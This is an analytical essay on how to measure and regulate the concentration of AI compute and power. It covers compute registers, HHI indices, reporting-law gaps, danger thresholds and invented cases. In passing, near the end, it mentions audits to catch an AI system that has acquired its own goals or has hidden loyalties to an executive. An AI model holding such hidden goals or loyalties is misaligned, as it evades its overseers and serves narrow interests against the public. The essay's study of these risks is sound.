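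Amodei's November proposals, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), go further on internal use. The five principles are risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI improving itself without people, and control over the pace of the whole field. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that companies would have to assess a frontier model whenever they started training it or using it internally. Evaluators or regulators would get the most sensitive information, with access similar to an employee's. The government could block internal use as well as sales.

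This would let a regulator see exclusive access as it developed, which no existing law reliably does. A regulator that enforced a waiting period before one model helped build the next would also need to know when each model was finished and what staff used it for. But the assessments would be about danger, so a company could comply fully without disclosing how much compute it had.

The proposals' prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes their reception outside Anthropic as chilly. The Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised comprehensive legislation, but a political scientist quoted by Stanton expects the administration to veto anything they pass.

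*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that would make auditors examine compute directly. In one version, a company would have to devote at least 70% of its compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results it publishes. Auditors inside the company would check the split. But these are shares of each company's own compute, so a company with a thousand chips and one with a million could both report 70%. To measure concentration, the regulator would also have to collect each company's total compute.

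### Why the reports don't add up to shares

A notification to the Commission shows that a training run passed a compute threshold but reveals very little about the developer's resources. An organisation with 20,000 H100e could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within two weeks, and it would send the same notice as Anthropic, which had about sixty times as many chips at the end of 2025.

Counting the notices doesn't help much to measure concentration, because the total depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, but under some laws, each version that a company sells might count separately.

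Reporting laws also miss some of the compute that developers rent. A model-based rule covers a training run whether the developer owns or rents the chips, but it leaves out the chips used for smaller experiments or to run copies of finished models, which are often most of the chips a developer uses. Rules based on data centres record the owner and the operator, but not the developer using the chips inside.

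Unreleased models may also fall outside the European rule. In the legal analysis *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, Zhang Ying (2026) notes that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. A company that never sold its best model could argue that it had nothing to report. The European Commission interprets the duty more broadly and tells developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The two positions conflict only if a developer has no plan to release the model, which is the case that matters most for exclusive access. Zhang finds that American state laws cover more of the training process but still tie their main disclosures to deployment.

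### Models that stay under the line

A FLOP threshold can miss a frontier model if its developer trains it efficiently. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to publish a report on each of them. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but a more secretive developer would not have to.

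The problem gets worse each year a threshold stays the same. At the sixfold yearly efficiency gain mentioned earlier, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take less than the EU's 10²⁵ after about fifteen months. A developer could then match today's model without crossing either threshold.

How a law adds up compute also matters. SB 53 counts later rounds of training together with the original run. A developer that used 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ in each of two rounds of reinforcement learning would exceed 10²⁶, even though no single stage would. But the total leaves out failed experiments, as well as a rival's compute when a developer learns from that rival's published answers.

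Capability thresholds avoid some of this, but they depend on someone testing the model at the right time, and a developer could postpone the test to avoid a duty. A simpler solution is to apply the duty to organisations instead of models. Anthropic was using over a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so a rule covering every large user of compute would have included it however efficient its training was. A second trigger based on test scores would still be needed to cover a small developer with an unusually good method.

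### A return that would allow the indices to be computed

A suitable return would cover every organisation that owns, operates or uses at least 0.1% of the world's AI compute. That threshold was about 20,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Government agencies would file too. The example below is a return for an invented company, Larch, which rents out chips and has its own AI laboratory.

| Item | Larch's confidential return for the quarter |
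|---|---|
| Ultimate controller | Its founder, with 55% of the votes |
| Chips owned | 3.0 million H100e |
| Chips operated | 3.4 million H100e, including 0.4 million that Rowan owns |
| Largest tenants | Altair: 1.6 million, 90 days' notice. Deneb: 0.6 million, fixed until 2029 |
| Used by its own AI laboratory | 0.8 million H100e |
| Used for everything else | 0.4 million H100e |
| Major training runs | One, of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
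| All research and training | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Models in internal use but not on sale | One, since 3 October, on 0.1 million H100e |
| Outsiders with access to it | Government testers only |

The form combines research and training into one total because the one major run was only a fifth of it. The notice periods show how much compute Altair could lose within a quarter. The last two items give the access lag directly and the number of chips running a model that nobody outside Altair can buy.

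Chip owners and the companies renting from them would report the same chips, so the regulator could check their returns against each other. If Larch reports renting 1.6 million H100e to Altair and Altair reports only 1 million, one of them has made a mistake or is hiding something. The regulator would also compare the total with chip makers' sales to find out how much compute belongs to organisations that did not file.

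Suppose six companies own all 10 million H100e in this invented world, with shares of 30%, 24%, 16%, 12%, 10% and 8%. Larch owns 30% and Rowan 10%, but Larch operates some of Rowan's chips, so their shares as operators are 34% and 6%. After tracing every lease, the regulator finds that Altair uses 40%, Deneb 20%, Larch 12%, two other companies 10% and 8%, and five small developers 2% each. The regulator squares and adds the shares privately and publishes only the last three columns.

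| Chips counted by | Exact HHI (confidential) | Published HHI | Equal holders | Number of holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 2,040 | 2,000 | 5.0 | 6 |
| Operator | 2,232 | 2,200 | 4.5 | 6 |
| User | 2,328 | 2,300 | 4.3 | 10 |

The public could follow all three scores from quarter to quarter without seeing any company's figures. The regulator could also publish the longest current access lag without naming the developer.

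One country's returns would not be enough to calculate a worldwide index. Suppose the American returns covered the 76% or so of the world's compute on which the US government has some legal claim. The remaining 24% could add anywhere from almost nothing (if thousands of small holders owned it) to 576 points (if one holder owned it all) to the index. Estimates from chip sales would narrow that range, but a reliable world figure would need similar returns from other countries, especially China.

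### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good commercial reasons to hide these figures. A rival that knew how much compute Altair spent on research, or when its lease with Larch could end, could use this to plan its own models or outbid Altair for the chips. Sarma and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which developers may be unwilling to track and share sensitive measurements unless others do too. Compulsory reporting removes part of that problem because everyone has to file.

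Owners can learn something about their rivals' shares even from an index. Larch could estimate its own 30% from chip-sales data. It could then use the published score of 2,000 and the number of owners to work out that its largest rival has between about 16% and 26%. If there were only three owners and the regulator published the exact HHI, each owner could calculate the other two shares exactly, because it would know their sum and the sum of their squares. It might not know which rival had which share, but that is usually easy to guess.

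Rounding scores helps protect secrets, and the regulator could also withhold any score based on fewer than about five holders. But this would often hide the score for frontier developers, which matters most if the concern is that one of them will gain a decisive lead. The regulator might instead publish only whether that score had risen or fallen by more than a set amount. Delaying publication would also protect secrets, but leads between developers now last only a few months, and Sarma and colleagues consider even annual assessments too slow if AI progress becomes very fast. A quarterly figure published three months late could come out after one developer had already gained a decisive lead.

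The security objection is strongest for the register itself, because a list of every large cluster and unreleased model would be useful to a spy or saboteur. The regulator can reduce this risk by collecting only what it needs. An HHI by owner or user requires no addresses, and an HHI by host state requires only the country. Large data centres are hard to hide, so records of tenants and unreleased models are probably more sensitive than the locations. The regulator could keep those records separately, on systems without an internet connection.

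### Burden and misuse

David Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, often with exemptions based on revenue or spending on training. Exempting small companies would hardly affect the HHI, as long as the regulator still had a good estimate of the world total.

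Most of the work for the remaining companies is probably agreeing on definitions. They know how many chips they own and what their tenants pay for, but they may not record whether an employee's AI agent was doing research, fixing a customer's problem or both. The Institute for Security and Technology warns about unclear terms in OpenAI's framework, citing a 2022 cyber incident law that still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A regulator could start with chips and leases, which are easier to define, and add internal use once auditors have worked out how to measure it.

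The hardest objection is that the government holding the register could misuse it. If heads of government pose more than half of the risk of extreme power concentration, as nonplus estimates, then a complete map of the country's compute could help the people most likely to cause the harm. An official could see which company had the strongest unreleased model, which landlords could shut it off and how much notice they had to give. The June export order showed how quickly officials can act against a developer. Lifland and colleagues worry about government malice or incompetence in rules that depend on subjective judgements of risk. A count of chips is harder to manipulate than a risk score, but officials could more easily use it to choose targets.

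Even without a register, a president could identify the largest owners, and a government that wanted to seize Colossus 1 could find it. Officials would learn most from the register about tenants, notice periods and internal models. Congress could give those records to a statistical agency outside the president's direct control and forbid their use for enforcement, as American law already does for some economic surveys. It could also require the agency to send its findings to Congress and the executive at the same time, and to report the government's own compute under the same rules.

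Such protections depend on later governments respecting them. In 1942 Congress lifted the confidentiality of census records for the duration of the war, and the Census Bureau then gave the authorities the names and addresses of some Japanese Americans. A compute register would hold far less about ordinary people, but a future Congress could open it just as easily. Destroying the individual returns after a year or two would limit the damage, but the register would still hold the latest returns, which would be the most useful to someone planning to take control of the chips.

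## At what level does concentration become dangerous?

There is no accepted figure for how concentrated AI can become before it is politically dangerous. Governments have capped shares of compute, but for other purposes, and one researcher has argued that half of the world's economy would be a turning point. Anyone else looking for a threshold has to borrow one from competition law, naval history or research on coups, and these tests often give different results for the same company.

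### Caps that governments and researchers have proposed

The most detailed caps were in an American export rule of January 2025. Cloud companies could get blanket permission to build data centres in most countries if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the top tier of countries, and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* noted in early 2026 that it had not formally done so.

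These percentages were shares of each company's own compute, so a company with 90% of the world's chips could have complied. The rule also set a minimum for the United States, which makes it a poor model for limiting how much compute one country holds.

A newer cap limits US chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the US government reviews exports of certain chips. Reuters' *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* (2026) reports that China may not receive more than half as many chips as American customers buy. The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that this would let China buy up to 850,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Chinese companies owned just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, so buying that many would raise their total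 by around 80%. The cap does not limit how many chips American customers can buy.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses mutual limits, enforced by mechanisms built into AI chips, that would stop any state from getting too far ahead of the others. Limiting how fast a state adds compute would be relatively feasible. Limiting what its AI can do would be more reliable but much harder, because the tests would have to withstand deliberate cheating. The states would still have to agree on how large a lead to allow.

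The nearest thing to an argued danger level is in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson. Today, countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks this could change once AI can do most work, because a country could then turn its output directly into more labour, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. The post illustrates this with the equation

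Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is the same for everyone. Suppose that one bloc has 60% of the world economy and another has 40%, and that the larger one starts by growing 1% a year. It has two-thirds of the total after 50 years and 86% after 90.

Half of the world economy is an important threshold because the other countries can trade with one another. A country with 25% would face a bloc with 75%, which would outgrow it. A country with more than half could refuse to trade with the rest and still outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it already has more than half.

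Davidson doesn't think half of world output is enough by itself. The leader would also have to accept slower growth for a while and stop others from copying its technology. Davidson considers the difficulty of stopping them the strongest objection to his argument. For example, American companies would compete to sell AI services to German factories, which would then be making the new robots. Keeping the technology at home would take a large, well-coordinated effort, perhaps by a group that had already staged a coup. Because the argument is about output, it doesn't carry over directly to a share of chips.

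### Tests based on shares

Competition law has its own market-share thresholds for dominance by a single company. In the AKZO case of 1991, the European Court of Justice treated a share of 50% as evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances. German law presumes dominance at 40%. In the American Alcoa case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly not enough.

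The reason for these thresholds partly applies to AI. When one supplier has half of the market, its rivals usually can't serve all its customers at short notice, so the customers have to accept its terms. But dominance is legal unless the company abuses it, and the thresholds are based on sales, so they don't cover a model that its developer doesn't release.

Another measure is the smallest number of actors that together hold more than half of the total, which cryptocurrency researchers call the Nakamoto coefficient. Half matters in Bitcoin because whoever controls most of the network's computing power can reverse recent payments. Nothing comparable happens when a group gets half of the world's AI chips. A low number does mean that a few people could reach an agreement that everyone else would have to live with, but they may not do so. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could probably assemble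 half of the world's AI compute between them, and they are fierce competitors.

A third possible threshold is the "two-power standard", which Britain adopted in the Naval Defence Act of 1889. It required a fleet at least as strong as the next two largest combined, because Britain expected that France and Russia might ally against it. For its rivals, a leader of that size is dangerous because no two of them can stop it together. Britain's experience also shows that a lead in numbers can quickly lose its value. In 1906 the new battleship HMS Dreadnought made every older one obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany could start the next naval race much less far behind. By 1912 Britain was aiming for only 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany. A new training method could devalue a lead in chips in the same way.

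The table applies these tests to the most recent figures. It gives owners' shares of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, developers' shares of the chips in operation on that date, and countries' shares of compute sold since 2022, as estimated in October 2026.

| Test | Owners | Developers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one hold over half? | No, Google has about 25% | No, OpenAI has about 11% | Yes, the United States has 72% |
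| Fewest that hold over half | Three or four | More than the five leaders, who have 38% | One |
| Is the leader larger than the next two combined? | Probably not | No | Yes |

Google is close to the two-power line, the point at which one owner has more compute than the next two combined. It owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, and the next two owners together had between 4.6 and 6.9 million. Google would exceed that total only if Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle owned nearly equal amounts. No developer is close to the line, since OpenAI used less than two-thirds as much compute as Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. The United States has more than twice as much compute as the rest of the world.

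Estimates of countries' shares vary, but not enough to change the result. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the United States about 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5%. This leaves at most 10% for a coalition of every country except the United States and China. The full report, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), therefore advises such a coalition to focus on research that doesn't require matching the leaders' scale. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI.

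Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, which is above the European and German thresholds for dominance but below the 90% that Hand considered enough for a monopoly. Nvidia has sold most of those chips and can't decide what they compute, so it is badly placed to seize power even though it exceeds thresholds designed to protect customers.

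Another yardstick is how the world's income is distributed today. By the 80,000 Hours figures mentioned earlier, no country has more than a quarter of it and no company has as much as 1%. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in $680 billion, or about 0.6% of a world GDP of $110 trillion. Even this overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of the goods it buys from others and GDP doesn't.

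A company with 1% of world GDP would have around $1.1 trillion a year, and no AI developer is near that. Google's share of compute, however, is about 25 times the company baseline, and the United States' share is nearly three times the country baseline. The baselines help identify unusual concentration, but exceeding them isn't necessarily dangerous. In 1960, the United States had about 40% of world GDP at market exchange rates, and most other countries still governed themselves.

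### Tests based on what the leader could do

Rivals and governments can contain a leader if they respond before it has turned its advantage into power. By this test, a lead is dangerous when

lead > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

Noticing a problem can take much longer than acting on it. Anthropic disabled two models within hours of the government's letter in June 2026, but the public didn't learn until November that the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold for AI-driven research. The lead among released models was only a month or two. A government may find out sooner than the public, but on these figures noticing could take longer than the whole lead.

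The leader also needs time, and how much depends on its route to power. Disabling an opponent's computers might take days. Outgrowing the world economy would take far longer, as Davidson's discussion of a single company shows. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion of factories and robots would have to double it almost nine times to overtake everyone else, even if they built nothing more. If the capital doubled every month, a lead of nine months would be enough. With a two-month lead, it would have to double every week. Davidson estimates that capital would double about once a year just after human-level AI, and at that rate the company would need a lead of almost nine years. He later added that faster growth was more plausible if AI research sped up first.

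This test tracks the danger more closely than any percentage share does, but every term in it is uncertain, and the time to notice is longest when the leader is hiding something.

Exclusive access is a simpler condition to state. It is met if one group has an AI capability that would help it seize power and nobody outside its control can use or resist anything comparable. In November 2026 Anthropic had a model that only its staff could use, so the exclusive part of the condition may have been met, unless OpenAI had something as good. There is no sign that the model could overpower a state. Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would worry only about moderate concentration, of a kind seen before in history. It is hard to decide which capabilities count. Hacking clearly does, but persuasion and strategy are harder to test.

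The last test is whether anyone could still reverse the concentration, because the definition of extreme power concentration includes entrenchment. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why AI could make power unusually permanent. Strikes and uprisings achieve little if machines do the work and the fighting. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator dies. And a single power that ruled the world would have no foreign enemies. Davidson adds that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to claim the energy and materials of the solar system.

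Concentration in AI still looks reversible by this standard. The lead among models has changed hands several times, the government lifted its June order in under three weeks, and landlords can take back some developers' chips. But a society might not discover that it had lost the ability to reverse course until it tried. Governments could test this earlier with drills, such as checking whether a ministry can work for a month without its main AI supplier.

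Some researchers want to be able to reverse a build-up of AI compute. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Daniel Kokotajlo's Plan A, an agreement that would begin with the United States and China. If it broke down, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing, either by using kill switches or by attacking sites in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that an attack would not start a world war. The plan relies on an estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

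### Three invented cases

The following companies and governments are invented to show where the tests disagree.

- Harbour owns 60% of the world's AI compute, and four other companies own 10% each. It rents its chips to competing developers on long leases. Auditors work inside the company, and it has obeyed several court rulings against it.
- Kestrel uses 15% of the compute. Three rivals use 25%, 20% and 20%, and twenty small developers use 1% each. Kestrel has a model that is nine months ahead of any other, especially at hacking. Only its staff use the model, and nobody else knows it exists.
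- Ten companies use 10% each. Their models are equally good, and they sell them to everyone. One government can order any of them to do anything, and its courts and parliament no longer resist.

| Test | Harbour | Kestrel | Ten companies, one government |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | 4,000 | 1,670 | 1,000 by company, 10,000 by government |
| One holder has over half | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm only by government |
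| Fewest with over half | 1 | 3 | 6 companies or 1 government |
| Leader exceeds next two combined | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm only by government |
| Lead exceeds response time | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Exclusive access | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| No longer reversible | No alarm | Unclear | Alarm |

Kestrel and the single government are both much closer to unchecked power than Harbour is. But if an analyst counts by company, Harbour triggers every share test and the other two cases trigger none. The HHI for Kestrel's world is even below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

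*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* helps explain this by separating the concentration of development, of the services that supply AI, and of control over what AI systems do. Harbour has a large share of a service, but its tenants decide what their models do. Kestrel leads in development and has sole control of the result. With the ten companies, only control is concentrated, and a table of companies doesn't show it.

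Harbour's share still matters because a new government could dismiss the auditors in a day, while building enough data centres to replace Harbour would take years. The 60% therefore measures how bad things could get if oversight failed, and the quality of the oversight determines how likely it is to fail.

No measure of share would reveal Kestrel, so someone would have to inspect its internal models or an employee would have to speak up. By the response-time test, Kestrel has nine months in which its rivals may not know there is anything to respond to.

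The ten companies are the hardest case for the idea that competition will protect people. The United States partly resembles this case because its government has legal claims on most of the world's compute, but its courts still overrule the government and voters have just given both houses of Congress to the opposition. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what safeguards would be necessary if the US government took direct control of the development of human-level AI. Its suggestions include compulsory regular reports and keeping the ability to stop if the work can't be done safely. These could prevent accidents, but a government that wanted to misuse the project could ignore the reports.

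Critics of Plan A raise a related worry in a discussion titled *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*. They fear that the two governments could sign the agreement and then drift into a more authoritarian version of it. A defender replies that this is equally true of the alternatives, and that Plan A would at least put frontier AI in more companies and countries and let the public see more. Whether power is reversible depends on who is trying to reverse it, since the kill switches would let China undo an American build-up but wouldn't let Americans undo one by their own government.

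### How fast a share is rising

Courts and rivals have time to adjust to a high share that has been stable for ten years, but they may not have time to adjust to a lower share that doubles every year. American merger regulators already consider both the level of concentration and the increase, and a political warning could be based on both too.

If people need R years to respond, and a share multiplies by g each year, the alarm has to go off at

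alarm level = danger level / g^R

The table uses a danger level of 50% purely as an example.

| Yearly growth in share | Response takes 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 45% | 41% |
| One-third | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Doubling | 42% | 25% | 12.5% |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 18% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their combined share grows by a third each year, as in Epoch AI's simple projection, it would reach the 28% alarm level in the middle of 2027 and 50% in the middle of 2029. Passing a law and building public data centres could easily take two years, so an authority that waited for 50% before starting could be two years late.

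How fast a developer's share grows is also a noisier signal than how large it is. A start-up that goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled its share without becoming important, and one large lease can change a developer's share overnight. An alarm based on growth should therefore trigger only above some minimum share and only if the growth lasts several quarters.

### The cost of being wrong

The right level for an alarm also depends on what people will do when it goes off. Suppose that acting needlessly costs F, and that acting in time prevents harm worth M. Acting is worthwhile if the chance p that the danger is real satisfies

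p > F / (F + M)

If the harm from dangerous concentration would be nine times as large as the harm from a false alarm, people should act when the probability of danger reaches 10%. If it would be 99 times as large, they should act at 1%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. On average, the experts gave the centralisation of power more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. The survey counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic, but also losses above $100 billion, which are far less severe than a permanent dictatorship. The estimates are averages of personal judgements and have not been checked against observed frequencies.

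Some responses to concentration create the same danger they are meant to prevent, so even the threat of permanently losing self-government doesn't justify every response to every signal. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Publicity about the danger could also prompt people to try to take power before someone else does. A president who broke up Harbour might end up controlling the pieces, which would turn the first invented case into the third.

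It makes more sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. An audit or a demand for information costs little and is easy to stop, so a small chance of danger can justify it. Seizing a company's chips should require much stronger evidence and approval from people who wouldn't control the chips afterwards. False alarms also reduce a regulator's credibility. If it announces a crisis every time a developer signs a large lease, few people will listen when Kestrel's model is discovered.

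### The case that this is an ordinary oligopoly

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that there is little to be alarmed about in the market for AI models. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap, but the paper argues that this makes AI a natural monopoly only if the training cost is large relative to the size of the market. It cites guesses that training GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. OpenAI perhaps spent another $5 billion on running its models, and it expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025, so the market is large enough for several firms.

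Companies that follow the leader can spend even less. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while DeepSeek trained a better model in late 2024 for just over $5 million, excluding research costs. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a second company could match the leader's current model two years later for an eighth of the cost.

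Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having many users will give one company an unbeatable advantage. Developers used to need ever more text written by people, but they now improve models largely by training them in artificial environments, which smaller companies can build too. Google looked like the obvious monopolist in 2017, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Between January and August 2025, the price of OpenAI's best model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a little market power may even be good, because it rewards innovation, and that the best policy for now could be to do nothing.

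This argument is strong on prices and consumer choice but weaker as reassurance about political power, partly because Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) find high concentration at several of the industry layers they examine. They argue that an unregulated oligopoly harms politics and national security as well as the economy, and that rules set in advance work better than lawsuits afterwards. Their article came out before DeepSeek's cheap models, though, so it probably underestimates how quickly others can follow at the model layer.

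The two sides also have different users in mind. Someone who wants help with a contract loses little by using a model that is six months old, especially if it is free, but the same lag could be disastrous for someone whose computers are under attack from the newest model. Fast followers can keep prices low for the first person without protecting the second. If AI never becomes good enough to replace soldiers, officials or AI researchers, the second situation will rarely arise and Goldstein and Salib's view will be broadly right. Hadshar's remark about current AI suggests that she would agree. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what AI will be able to do, which can't be determined from today's concentration figures.

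### Would fewer developers be safer?

Some people think the world would be safer with fewer developers, because a company without rivals has less reason to rush an unsafe model to market. 80,000 Hours adds that if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, terrorists would find it harder to use AI to make biological weapons, and that great-power war would end if one country held all the power. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave reckless competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continue. They rated its expected severity among the highest of the 24 risks in the study, alongside the centralisation of power.

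A regulator would also find three companies easier to inspect than three hundred. But each of the three would be harder to punish if the country depended on it, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to check its models for hidden loyalties.

80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and better technical methods could reduce the dangers of competition without a monopoly. Getting to a monopoly might be more dangerous than having one, because rivals who expect the winner to take everything will take larger risks to avoid losing. Some precautions help with both problems. For example, an audit for tampering can catch an AI system that has acquired its own goals as well as one that secretly serves a chief executive.

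Cotra sees the same conflict between preventing dominance and leaving time for safety work, and adds that keeping several companies level would be hard to do precisely. She therefore prefers rules about access and about whom the models obey, rather than rules about the number of companies.

William MacAskill would accept a monopoly under certain conditions. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he proposes an international project that would be the only one allowed to develop human-level AI, or would at least have no serious competitor. The project would also have to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. His best guess at a design gives the United States 52% of the votes and divides control of the chips and model weights among the members.

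Every test based on share would flag this project, because it would control all frontier development by design. Whether it would be dangerous depends on the voting rules and on who could physically stop it. With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any decision that needed only a simple majority, so the other members would have to rely for protection on decisions that needed a larger majority, and on chips and weights that the United States couldn't use without them.
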